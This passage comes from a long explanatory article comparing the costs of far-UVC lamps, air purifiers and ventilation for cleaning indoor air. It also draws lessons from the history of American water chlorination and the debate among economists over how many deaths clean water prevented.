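| Total | $517 | $1,017 |
| Per eACH | $53 | $104 |

Kaufman's $53 excludes labor. The electrician's fee is based on a rule of thumb from the Aerolamp's makers, who told Complex Systems to budget as much for professional installation as for the lamps.

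The best purifier in Binder's table, the AirFanta 3Pro, also costs $53 per eACH. It is a cube with HEPA panels for sides and four computer fans in the lid, and CDRinfo gives its stated output as 702 cubic meters an hour. That would add 9.4 eACH in the example room, so $53 per eACH implies a total of about $500 over five years. Replacement filters are a large part of that total. CDRinfo lists them at about €50 and recommends changing them at least once a year, though they may last only a month in heavy smoke. Changing them once a year comes to about €200 over five years.

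Other purifiers can cost more to run. HouseFresh's *Winix 5520 review* estimates that power and filters for that household machine cost $146.51 a year, or $733 over five years, excluding the purchase price. Running it only during office hours would use less electricity.

### Noise and large rooms

Kaufman owns an AirFanta and finds it hard to hold a conversation near it when it runs at full speed. So he recalculated the costs with the purifiers at half speed, assuming this halves their output.

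| Device | Example room, full speed | Example room, half speed | Room 8 times as large, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerolamp (silent) | $53 | $53 | $230 |
| AirFanta 3Pro | $53 | $106 | $848 |
| Box fan with MERV-13 filter | $79 | $158 | $1,264 |
| Corsi–Rosenthal box | $95 | $190 | $1,520 |

A purifier cleans the same volume of air per hour in any room, so its cost per eACH rises in proportion to the room's volume. Light keeps working until something absorbs it, as Nardell (2022) points out, so a lamp treats more air in a room where the beam can travel farther. Ignoring reflections,

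average fluence rate = lamp output × average distance the light travels ÷ room volume

In the larger room, which measures 20 by 12 meters, a new lamp adds only 2.2 eACH, but that is equivalent to about 1,300 cubic meters of clean air an hour, compared with 870 in the example room. If the ceiling is also 6 meters high, Kaufman estimates that the lamp costs $316 per eACH and the AirFanta $2,035. In a very small room the purifier does better, because the lamp may need dimming to protect anyone sitting near it.

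Some of these figures favor the lamp too much. The $230 seems to leave out the dimming that Kaufman counted in the smaller room. With dimming included, the lamp averages 1.9 eACH and costs about $272. Doubling the purifiers' costs at half speed also slightly overstates them, since a slower fan uses less electricity and clogs its filters more slowly.

Even so, the lamp has a considerable advantage in large rooms. Reaching 5 eACH in the larger room would take three Aerolamps, compared with five AirFantas at full speed or nine at half speed.

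### What Binder changed and what he disputes

Binder replied that he had missed the Aerolamp and added it to his post. He agreed that lamps do better in larger rooms and that noise can be a problem. But he pointed out that $500 does not buy a fully certified consumer product. Kaufman conceded this and said the makers were working on a certified version that should also cost less.

Binder also suspected that Kaufman had exaggerated how much output purifiers lose at lower speeds. Kaufman replied with two low-speed tests, one of which found a 40% loss for the AirFanta. At that output, the AirFanta costs about $88 per eACH in the example room rather than $106. That is still more than a lamp on a shelf, but less than one that an electrician has wired in.

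The dispute about k, the microbe's susceptibility to the light, matters much more. Kaufman's 11.6 eACH is the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, whose values range from 0.44 to 44. The same lamp therefore costs from about $14 to $1,400 per eACH, depending on the microbe. Binder prefers k values from benchtop tests. Kaufman wondered whether those are less realistic for actual rooms, but said he didn't know much about it and had used the program's defaults.

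The Aerolamp's makers say its emitter puts out about 100 milliwatts. If the light travels 6 meters on average, the fluence rate in the example room is about 0.8 microwatts per square centimeter, and Kaufman's median corresponds to a k of about 4. With Kitagawa's k of 1.06 for the COVID-19 virus, the lamp's average would fall from 9.8 eACH to 2.6. The table's figures for the other rooms include the same reduction, and the figures for all rooms include the lamp's dimming.

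| Room | AirFanta, full speed | AirFanta, 40% less output | Aerolamp, k of 4 | Aerolamp, k of 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m³ | $53 | $88 | $53 | $200 |
| 600 m³ | $424 | $707 | $272 | $1,030 |
| 1,440 m³ (6-meter ceiling) | $1,018 | $1,696 | $369 | $1,390 |

With the lower k, the lamp is cheaper per eACH than the purifier only in the tallest room, and only if the purifier has to be quiet. With a k of 12.4, the highest bench figure for a coronavirus, the lamp would cost just $17 per eACH in the example room. The Leeds experiments suggest that light may work even better in real rooms. Binder could therefore be right about ordinary offices or wrong by a wide margin, and finding better prices wouldn't settle the question. For now, purifiers look like the safer purchase for a small room where people tolerate some noise, and lamps for a large hall.

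### Ducts, upper-room lamps and outdoor air

In *Against In-Duct UV* (2026), Kaufman estimates that putting ultraviolet lamps inside ventilation ducts, where nobody is exposed to the light, costs $1,000 to $3,000 over five years for a system moving 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute. About 15% of that air comes from outdoors and needs no cleaning. A MERV-13 filter removes half the pathogen from the rest, leaving the equivalent of 425 cubic feet a minute for the lamps to clean. The lamps clean about 90% of that.

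That works out to $2.61 to $7.84 per cubic foot per minute, or about $115 to $345 per eACH in the example room, not including the cost of running the fan all day. Without a good filter in the duct, twice as many pathogens would reach the lamps, so the lamps would cost half as much per eACH. But in that case it is usually cheaper to add the filter first, if the fan is strong enough to push air through it.

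Upper-room ultraviolet light may be the cheapest method. Rethink Priorities judged it more cost-effective than the other ways of improving indoor air. *Are far UVC interventions overhyped* cites an estimate from an unpublished study that one air change costs $135.91 by ventilation and $14.44 by germicidal ultraviolet. A ninefold difference is plausible because the light can be much stronger above people's heads, but an unpublished estimate is weak evidence for it. Upper-room systems also need a specialist to install them, because a badly aimed lamp can quickly injure people's eyes.

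Extra ventilation is expensive mainly because of the energy it uses. Abboushi (2022) cites an estimate for American schools in which MERV-13 filters, plus enough extra air to bring infection risk below 1%, raised annual energy costs about fivefold. Opening a window costs nothing in mild weather, but in cold weather each extra air change per hour in the example room needs about 0.5 kilowatts of heat. If a third of the 11,000 hours are that cold, the heat costs about $275 with electric heaters at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and perhaps $90 with a heat pump.

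### Could lamps get much cheaper?

The Aerolamp draws about 10 watts and emits about 0.1 watts of germicidal light, so it is about 1% efficient. This inefficiency adds little to the cost, since five years of electricity costs less than a pair of filters. The lamp's lifetime affects the cost more. Its makers told Complex Systems that the emitter lasts at least 10,000 hours, and perhaps 13,000 or 14,000, before falling to 70% of its initial output. That is five or six years in an office, but little more than a year in a hospital that runs it continuously. Five years of continuous use would take about four lamps.

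One Japanese company makes all the emitters that the Aerolamp's makers consider the best. Misha Gurevich, their chief executive, estimates that an emitter would cost $15 to $20 even without the manufacturer's profit. Many competing lamps sell for $2,000 or more, which Gurevich attributes to small companies needing high margins to survive. His chief scientist, Vivian Belenky, thinks $100 lamps are possible within a couple of years without new technology.

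A solid-state emitter, a chip like the one in an LED bulb, would be even cheaper. Chip factories need enormous investment, but each additional chip costs very little. *Solid-State Far-UVC Emission* (Götting and Belenky, 2024) reports on a June 2023 workshop where 25 scientists, industry experts and funders met to set performance targets for such devices. By one estimate, reaching factory scale would take 5 to 10 years and tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

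Cheaper lamps would not make installation cheaper. If the lamp fell from $500 to $50 and the electrician still charged $500, the installed price would fall only from $1,000 to $550. Plug-in lamps would avoid the electrician's charge, but anyone can unplug them.

### From one classroom to a country

There seems to be no published total for equipping a whole country, but the price per classroom gives a rough idea. Jacob Swett, who runs the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, estimates in Complex Systems' *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett* that far-UVC costs a little over $1,000 per classroom per year, or about $30 per child. For the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools, that would be $1.5 billion a year. Two or three Aerolamps per classroom, including installation, would cost $13 to $20 per child per year, or up to $1 billion a year for all pupils.

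Swett puts the cost of respiratory infections in the United States in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and says that some analyses find benefits tens to hundreds of times the cost of far-UVC. A few assumptions are enough to produce a ratio in the tens. In the Imperial College model, lamps in a random tenth of non-residential space prevented 7% of infections in an influenza-like epidemic. If equipping every school for $1 billion prevented 7% of all respiratory infections, and these cost $200 billion a year, the benefit would be $14 billion, or 14 times the cost.

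That ratio of 14 depends mostly on the model's assumption that lamps block 80% of transmission wherever they are installed. If they block 20%, the ratio falls to perhaps 3 or 4. The ratio would be about 1 if it counted only what governments and insurers pay for treatment, which one estimate put at about $50 billion in 2016.

Matysik and colleagues, whose model covers restaurants, offices and waiting rooms, found larger benefits:

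| Benefits divided by costs | Switzerland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Normal winter (22 weeks) | 30–290 | 10–110 |
| COVID-like pandemic (4-week wave) | 65–430 | 30–190 |
| Severe pandemic (8-week wave) | 2,300–20,500 | 1,000–9,000 |

These figures include medical costs, lost work and a monetary value for healthy years of life. The number of infections avoided comes from the CERN airborne model rather than a trial, and Matysik and colleagues acknowledge that it needs real-world validation. Still, at the bottom of the German range, lamps would break even in a normal winter if they delivered a tenth of the modeled benefit.

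The lamps look much less cost-effective when judged by trial results instead of a model. PETRA, the Australian nursing home trial, used about 45 ultraviolet units per home. Installing 45 Aerolamps, running them 12 hours a day and replacing each one once in five years would cost about $14,000 a year. PETRA's best estimate was 9% fewer infections, or about seven fewer a year in a home with 88 residents, so each infection prevented would cost about $2,000. If one infection in ten leads to a hospital stay, as Shoubridge and Rogers's national estimate implies, each stay avoided would cost about $20,000.

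This cost might be worth paying, but the return is far below a hundredfold. The lamps could also have no benefit, since PETRA's result is compatible with no effect. Installing them at this density in all of England's 15,000 care homes would cost about $200 million a year, or less if most homes are smaller than those in PETRA.

### Ordinary winters and rare catastrophes

The benefit-cost ratios for pandemics apply only if a pandemic happens, and Swett puts the chance of one at 2% to 3% a year. At 2.5%, the German ratio for a COVID-like wave falls from between 30 and 190 to between about 1 and 5, although a real pandemic would bring more than one wave. The ratio for a severe pandemic falls to between 10 and 90 if the annual chance is 1%, about the same as for a normal winter, and to between 1 and 9 if it is 0.1%.

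So if only everyday illness counts, lamps are a good investment provided the models are roughly right about colds and flu. Belenky is unsure about this. She thinks people may catch the average cold mostly through long, close contact, in which case lamps would prevent few of them. Filters are the safer bet here, because they also remove smoke, pollen and dust, and those benefits don't depend on how colds spread. For most private homes, even Gurevich thinks a $500 lamp is not worth the money, though it might be at $100. (Belenky, who has a new baby, disagrees.)

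If only catastrophes count, the benefits of removing smoke and pollen are excluded, and the case depends on how likely and how deadly a severe pandemic is. Doubling the odds, whether because of AI or anything else, doubles the expected benefit. Large halls and transport hubs become more attractive places for lamps because strangers mix there and each lamp cleans more air in a big space. Belenky is more confident about pandemics than about colds because she expects a very contagious disease to spread through shared air. Lamps may therefore be more useful against such a disease, but that doesn't make it easier to stop, because a higher R0 requires a larger cut in transmission.

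She also expects lamps to be hard to sell on this basis, because "people hate paying for prevention". An owner who cared only about pandemics would have a reason to keep the lamps off in ordinary years, since use wears them out. Everyday benefits help pay for the equipment and therefore also give people a reason to leave it on.

### Poorer countries

A reader in Nigeria calculated that an Aerolamp would cost about ₦650,000, or nine months' pay at the minimum wage, and that a $2,500 lamp would cost almost four years' pay. Kaufman recommended a filter instead, because Nigerian cities have a lot of dust and pollution, which ultraviolet light does not remove. He found a purifier that would add roughly 4 eACH in the example room for about ₦120,000, still more than a month and a half's pay. Dirty air also clogs filters quickly, so replacements could soon cost more than the machine. In warm places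 where the outdoor air is tolerable, opening windows is much cheaper than either.

The potential benefits are also larger in countries where tuberculosis is common. Belenky, who sells the lamps, says that preliminary results from a South African trial with guinea pigs show far-UVC preventing 90% of tuberculosis transmission from hospital wards. The full results could differ, but 90% would be in line with what upper-room light has achieved in similar experiments. But a tuberculosis specialist wrote in Time that companies showed little interest in such products before COVID-19 because most of the customers were in poor countries.

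## How water chlorination spread, and how clean air is being adopted

Supporters of clean indoor air often compare it to drinking water, which cities began disinfecting with chlorine a little over a century ago. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) makes the same comparison, writing that water treatment and sewers "revolutionized public health" and that buildings still need similar systems. Chlorination is a good example of a passive defense because it protects everyone who uses tap water. It spread through American cities in about a decade without a randomized trial. However, it probably saved fewer lives than people usually claim, and air is much harder than water to treat and test.

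### Emergency use in England

The first uses of chlorine in public water supplies were responses to outbreaks. Race (1918), in *Chlorination of Water*, describes how Sims Woodhead disinfected Maidstone's water mains in 1897, after a typhoid epidemic. In 1904 and 1905, floods carried typhoid bacteria into Lincoln's reservoirs and filters. Alexander Houston treated the works with about one part per million of chlorine, and bacterial tests were soon satisfactory.

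Many people in Lincoln complained about the taste. Some also said the water harmed plants, fish and birds and drew too much tannin out of their tea, though nobody produced evidence for this. Houston kept a cage of goldfish in the treated water as a continuous check.

German scientists were harder to convince because they wanted chlorine to kill practically every microbe within minutes. They tested up to a liter of water for a single species, and one objected in 1911 that even 40 parts per million of chlorine did not always destroy cholera and typhoid bacteria. By 1916, according to Race, they seemed to accept that their standards had been too strict. By then, American cities were using a small fraction of 40 parts per million.

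### Jersey City in 1908

Jersey City's contract with a private company required "pure and wholesome" water. The company began delivering untreated water from a new reservoir at Boonton in 1904. On a few days each year, usually after floods, the water contained a lot of bacteria, and the city sued. In 1908 the court told the company to pay for sewers upstream or propose another solution within three months.

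The company's adviser, the physician John Leal, thought sewers would do little because he believed most of the bacteria washed in from soil, streets and manured fields. He hired the engineer George Fuller, who took 99 days to design and build a plant that fed dissolved bleaching powder into the water as it left the reservoir. The plant began operating on September 26, 1908.

Leal did not ask the public first. *How One Man Poisoned a City's Water Supply* calls this "a staggering risk" and quotes the historian Michael McGuire, who writes that Leal had no time for a pilot study. If the equipment had delivered a large overdose, the idea would have been abandoned. The closest thing to an American trial had taken place a few weeks earlier at the Chicago stockyards, where Fuller's colleague George Johnson added the same powder to filtered creek water for the animals.

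The city fought the new plant in court. *A Public Health Giant Step*, a centenary article, suggests that this was largely about money, because the city still wanted the company to build the sewers. In 1909 the city's water commissioners traveled to a waterworks convention in Milwaukee to try to stop the profession from endorsing Leal's process. Leal was not neutral either, because his employer would have had to pay for the sewers.

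In May 1910 the court's special master ruled that the process made the water pure and wholesome and left "no deleterious substances" in it. He based his finding on the disappearance of bacteria from the water and did not require evidence that fewer people were catching typhoid.

No one yet understood how the process worked, either. Leal testified that chlorine killed bacteria by releasing oxygen. Hundreds of cities were already using chlorine by the time Race found that adding ammonia to bleach stopped it from oxidizing organic matter but made it kill bacteria faster, so Leal's explanation was probably wrong.

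### From one city to a thousand

Many Americans disliked the idea of chemicals in their water. In DrexelNow's *How Two Men Helped Rid the U.S. of Typhoid*, McGuire quotes an MIT professor who said in 1894 that "the idea itself of chemical disinfection is repellent". People had some reason to be suspicious, because food manufacturers were adding cheap chemicals to their products and many medicines were useless mixtures.

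The opposition did not last long. By 1914, 21 million people were drinking chlorinated water, just over half of those on a municipal supply. Race counted more than 1,000 North American cities and towns using it by 1918. (CDC's *History of Drinking Water Treatment* puts the number that followed Jersey City within a decade in the "thousands", which looks too high.) By 1941, 85% of the country's 5,372 treatment plants used chlorine.

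Federal rules mostly came later. In 1914 the government set a bacterial standard for the water on trains and ships that crossed state lines, but general federal regulation of public supplies began only with the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not require nationwide disinfection of water from rivers and lakes until 1989, by which time nearly every large city had been doing it for decades.

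In 1974, chemists discovered that chlorine reacts with natural organic matter in water to form chloroform and similar compounds, some of which may cause cancer. By then, people had been drinking these by-products for 66 years. The EPA limited them in 1979 and later tightened the limit, and utilities adjusted their treatment but kept disinfecting the water. The World Health Organization considers the risk from the by-products extremely small compared with the risk from poorly disinfected water.

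### How many deaths did clean water prevent?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2005 paper by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller. They studied 13 large American cities, where total mortality fell by 30% and infant mortality by 62% between 1900 and 1936. Because the cities started filtering and chlorinating their water in different years, Cutler and Miller could compare a city's death rate after treatment began with its own earlier trend and with cities that had not changed their treatment. They concluded that clean water caused 43% of the fall in total mortality and 74% of the fall in infant mortality.

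The economists Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019) then tried to reproduce this. In *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, they report that 79 of the 410 infant death counts were wrong. Most of the errors seem to have come from a single mistake affecting nine cities between 1910 and 1917. For those years, Cutler and Miller had separate death counts for white and nonwhite residents, and they weighted each count by the group's share of the population, a method that works for death rates but not for counts.

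Suppose a city is 90% white and records 900 white and 150 Black infant deaths. The correct total is 1,050, but multiplying each number by the group's share of the population gives 810 + 15, or 825. If this error entered the counts around 1910, when the city began filtering its water, infant deaths would seem to fall by a fifth even if the true number stayed the same. Correcting the counts reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality from 35% to 12%. Cutler and Miller (2020) accept this correction in *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”*.

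They still disagree about total mortality, mainly because nobody knows exactly how many people lived in each city between censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates published at the time by the Census Bureau, which assumed each city was still adding as many people a year as it had in the previous decade. Detroit was growing much faster. For 1917, the Bureau's method implies about 600,000 residents and 1,894 deaths per 100,000. Drawing a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives over 800,000 residents and a rate of 1,405. Cutler and Miller used the straight-line method for later years, and that switch alone would make Detroit's death rate seem to drop by a quarter.

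The table shows how much the estimate depends on choices like this one.

| Data and method | Estimated effect of filtration on total mortality |
|---|---|
| Original 2005 estimate | −15% |
| Data errors corrected | −12% |
| Corrected, with Anderson and colleagues' dates for the start of treatment | −9% |
| The same dates, counting part-years as full years | −14% |
| Corrected, with straight-line populations throughout | −8% |
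| One data error corrected, without separate trends for each city | −6% |
| 25 cities, 1900–1940, allowing for sewage treatment and milk rules | −1% to −2%, not significant |

Cities often introduced filtration gradually, so the choice of date matters. Philadelphia, for example, opened its first filter plant in 1902 and its largest in 1909. Anderson and colleagues date the city's filtration to 1906, while Cutler and Miller originally used 1908 and now prefer 1909.

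Cutler and Miller tested all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates and found that none produced an estimate outside their confidence interval. But their corrected estimate of 12% has a p-value of 0.03, which implies an interval from roughly 1% to 22%, so estimates could differ widely and still fall inside it.

Both teams published final versions in 2022. Cutler and Miller (2022) still attribute 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, found that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11% to 12% but that none of the other measures they studied contributed to the decline.

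Anderson and colleagues have the better argument about population, because the 1920 census showed that some of the Bureau's projections were badly wrong. Cutler has since co-authored a paper that used the same 13 cities and estimated the effect of filtration at about 4%. Clean water therefore seems unlikely to have caused nearly half of the decline, though it could still have caused an important part.

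### What chlorine added

Most of this dispute is about water filters. The evidence that chlorine reduced deaths is weaker, even though advocates of clean air usually cite chlorination. Anderson, Charles and Rees studied 25 cities and found no evidence that chlorine lowered mortality overall, according to their summary in *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* (National Bureau of Economic Research).

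A second study by the group did find that chlorination reduced Black infant mortality by 9% and deaths from diarrhea among Black children under two by 17%, with no visible effect on white infants. The researchers suggest that Black children were more vulnerable because more of them were malnourished or because their families had more difficulty affording to boil water. In some cities, chlorine may also have added little because filters had already removed most of the bacteria.

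Clean water almost certainly reduced typhoid, and Anderson and colleagues agree that filtration greatly reduced deaths from it. But even in Jersey City, the typhoid record supports less credit for chlorine than it usually gets. The city had 80 typhoid deaths per 100,000 people in 1895. It then changed its water source, and the rate fell to 40.6 by 1898. By 1906, with water from Boonton, it was 21.4. The rate had therefore fallen by nearly three-quarters before Leal added any chlorine.

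Clean water also did little against infections that spread in other ways. Water filtration cut diarrhea deaths among young children by about 15% in the cooler months but had little apparent effect from June to September, when most of these deaths occurred. Anderson and colleagues think the summer cases came from spoiled food or contact between people. Air cleaning has the same limitation if people catch most colds at home or in close conversation.

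### Standards for indoor air

ASHRAE 241, a 2023 standard from a society of heating and ventilation engineers, requires 30 cubic feet per minute of clean air (about 51 cubic meters per hour) for each person in an office and 40 (about 68) for each person in a classroom. Outdoor air, filtered air and air disinfected by germicidal lamps all count toward these amounts.

This can give a very different answer from the CDC's advice to aim for at least 5 air changes per hour, as these two rooms show:

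| Room | ASHRAE 241 | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m³ classroom with 25 people | 1,700 m³ per hour (8.5 eACH) | 1,000 m³ per hour (5 eACH) |
| 75 m³ office with 4 people | 204 m³ per hour (2.7 eACH) | 375 m³ per hour (5 eACH) |

ASHRAE's approach makes more sense for preventing an epidemic, because a crowded room is more likely to contain an infectious person and exposes more people to them. But neither document is binding on building owners unless a government adopts it or it is written into a contract.

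Belgium has gone further, passing a law in 2022 that covers enclosed places open to the public, such as restaurants and gyms. It provides for carbon dioxide meters, risk assessments and improvement plans. The stricter of its two target levels is less than 900 parts per million of carbon dioxide, or 40 cubic meters of clean air per person per hour, of which at least 25 must come from outdoors. The act left much of the detail and timing to later decrees, so it did not immediately change the air in these places.

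### Who checks the devices?

In the United States, EPA treats a germicidal lamp as a "pesticide device". Companies may not make false or misleading claims about these devices, but EPA does not review their performance before sale. A disinfecting vapor, by contrast, counts as a pesticide, so its maker must submit evidence and obtain registration before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates lamps marketed for medical purposes and has some authority over any electronic product that emits radiation.

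A company can sell a lamp to a school without any federal agency having checked how well it cleans the air. The American exposure limits that installers follow come from a private association. Good and bad new products can therefore reach the market equally easily, and most school officials cannot tell them apart. By contrast, Jersey City's water company had to defend its chlorination process in court for 38 days.

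### Public money for clean air

The largest new American program is ARPA-H's BREATHE, with a budget of roughly $150 million. Its goal is integrated systems that reduce pathogens and allergens in buildings (ARPA-H, *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*). One team, led by Poppy Health, will receive up to $39 million (Casey, 2026, *CU Experts Tapped for Indoor Air Quality Improvement Initiative*). According to ARPA-H, teams have demonstrated biosensors and risk-assessment technologies in Washington.

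Most of this work is about detecting a problem and responding to it. A building that increases its airflow when a sensor finds a virus could save a lot of energy, but the sensor might have difficulty recognizing a virus that an attacker had engineered. Running the equipment at a moderate level all the time would avoid that problem. The sensors could still be very useful for showing whether lamps and filters work in occupied rooms.

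Biodefense funds could provide much more money. In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of Blueprint Biosecurity propose changing the rules for Project BioShield, through which the government spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on countermeasures. The law restricts that money to threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally recognized. Swett and Patel want Congress to remove this restriction, and they want health officials to look regularly for promising technologies other than drugs, such as those that clean the air.

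They compare this with DARPA, the military research agency, which began with space technology and later supported computing and mRNA. The comparison is a little flattering, since DARPA also funded many projects that failed. Their stronger argument is that a list of known agents is a poor guide to what an attacker might make.

Removing the list would not guarantee money for clean air, though. Officials would still have to choose lamps and filters over vaccines and drugs, which have more supporters and, in many cases, better trial evidence. Swett and Patel's employer also exists partly to promote the technologies that would benefit.

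### One waterworks and millions of buildings

In 1908 one company could protect all of Jersey City by treating its water at a single point, without persuading any household to install or maintain anything. The United States had 5,372 water treatment plants in 1941, whereas today it has about 6 million commercial buildings and well over 100 million homes. Each building has an owner who may not care about its air. Chlorinated water also reached people's homes, where far-UVC lamps and air purifiers are least likely to be running.

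Water was also easier to test than air. A laboratory could cheaply count the bacteria in a sample and look for gut bacteria as a sign of sewage. Jersey City's operators began with 1.4 parts per million of chlorine and had cut the dose to 0.2 by April 1909. No comparable test exists for airborne viruses, which are sparse, hard to collect and easy to kill during sampling.

Carbon dioxide meters are the nearest substitute, but they measure only ventilation. A seated adult exhales about 18 liters of carbon dioxide an hour. With 40 cubic meters of outdoor air per person per hour, the level in a room settles at about 870 parts per million. If the room instead gets 25 cubic meters from outdoors and 15 from a filter, it still meets Belgium's airflow target, but the meter shows about 1,140. Germicidal lamps don't affect the reading at all. An owner who relied on the meter alone would have no reason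 to buy a filter or a lamp.

Chlorinating water was also much cheaper per person than putting lamps in classrooms would be. Johnson put the cost of chlorine treatment at 14 cents per million gallons, or $5.60 a day for a city of about 200,000 people. That is one cent per person per year, perhaps 35 to 40 cents in today's money. Lamps for American classrooms would cost roughly $13 to $30 per child per year, dozens of times as much, and would protect children only at school. Chlorine was so cheap that its use kept spreading even when the First World War cut off European supplies and the price of bleaching powder quadrupled between 1914 and 1916.

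This comparison is somewhat unfair to clean air, because it leaves out the reservoirs, pipes and filters that cities had already paid for. Few people would call a whole water system cheap. Many buildings have no equivalent network that needs only a small addition, though those with central ducts come closest.

The diseases also differ. Typhoid killed people in American cities every year, and officials could watch deaths fall. At its 1906 rate, Jersey City would have had about 43 typhoid deaths a year. Colds and flu are just as visible, but people are used to them, and nobody has shown convincingly how many cases clean air prevents. A catastrophic pandemic might not happen for decades, so the owner of even an excellent air-cleaning system might never see any evidence that it would work in one.

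Liability helped push Jersey City's water company to use chlorine, but it may discourage building owners from installing germicidal lamps. The company had promised wholesome water in writing, and the city could test the water and sue if it fell short. An office worker who catches flu usually can't tell whether it came from the office, the train or a child at home, so a landlord has little reason to fear a lawsuit over stale air. An eye injury caused by a lamp is much easier to trace.

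### Does the comparison support acting now?

The best argument for following the water example is that waiting for proof of fewer deaths would have taken far too long. Economists with more than 30 years of records from 13 to 25 cities still disagree about whether filtration reduced total mortality by 1% or 12%, and officials in 1908 could not have measured the effect any better. But those officials knew that contaminated water spread typhoid and could see that chlorine removed bacteria cheaply, which was reason enough to use it. Small trials of clean air may likewise miss a worthwhile benefit.

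German scientists rejected chlorine partly because it did not kill everything, even though killing most of the dangerous bacteria would have helped a great deal. Similarly, an air purifier can be useful even if it would not stop a measles outbreak. When chemists discovered chlorine's by-products, regulators limited them without abandoning the technology. Regulators might be able to limit the ozone from far-UVC lamps in the same way, with the advantage that researchers already know about it.

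But people remember chlorination because it succeeded. The early ultraviolet lamps in schools and glycol vapors in barracks are closer precedents for today's devices, since they treated air in the same kinds of rooms. They also had impressive laboratory results, but both largely fell out of use after mostly disappointing trials. In 1945, anyone reasoning from the example of water would have expected them to spread everywhere.

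Randomized trials are much easier for air than they were for water. A water company could not easily give chlorine to only half the households on the same pipe, but researchers did the equivalent with lamps and purifiers in the nursing home trials. The lack of trials in 1908 therefore does not justify skipping them now. Schools can still install filters while researchers find out how many infections they prevent, because filters have few risks and their effects on the air are well understood.

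The water example probably applies best to organizations that own many crowded rooms, such as school districts, hospital groups and transit agencies. They can buy equipment in bulk, employ someone to maintain it and write a required amount of clean air per person into a contract, much as Jersey City's contract set a requirement for its water. Inspectors could release harmless particles to check the ventilation and filters, and use a light meter to check the lamps. A school district could refuse to pay a contractor whose classrooms failed these tests, without having to prove that any child had been infected there.
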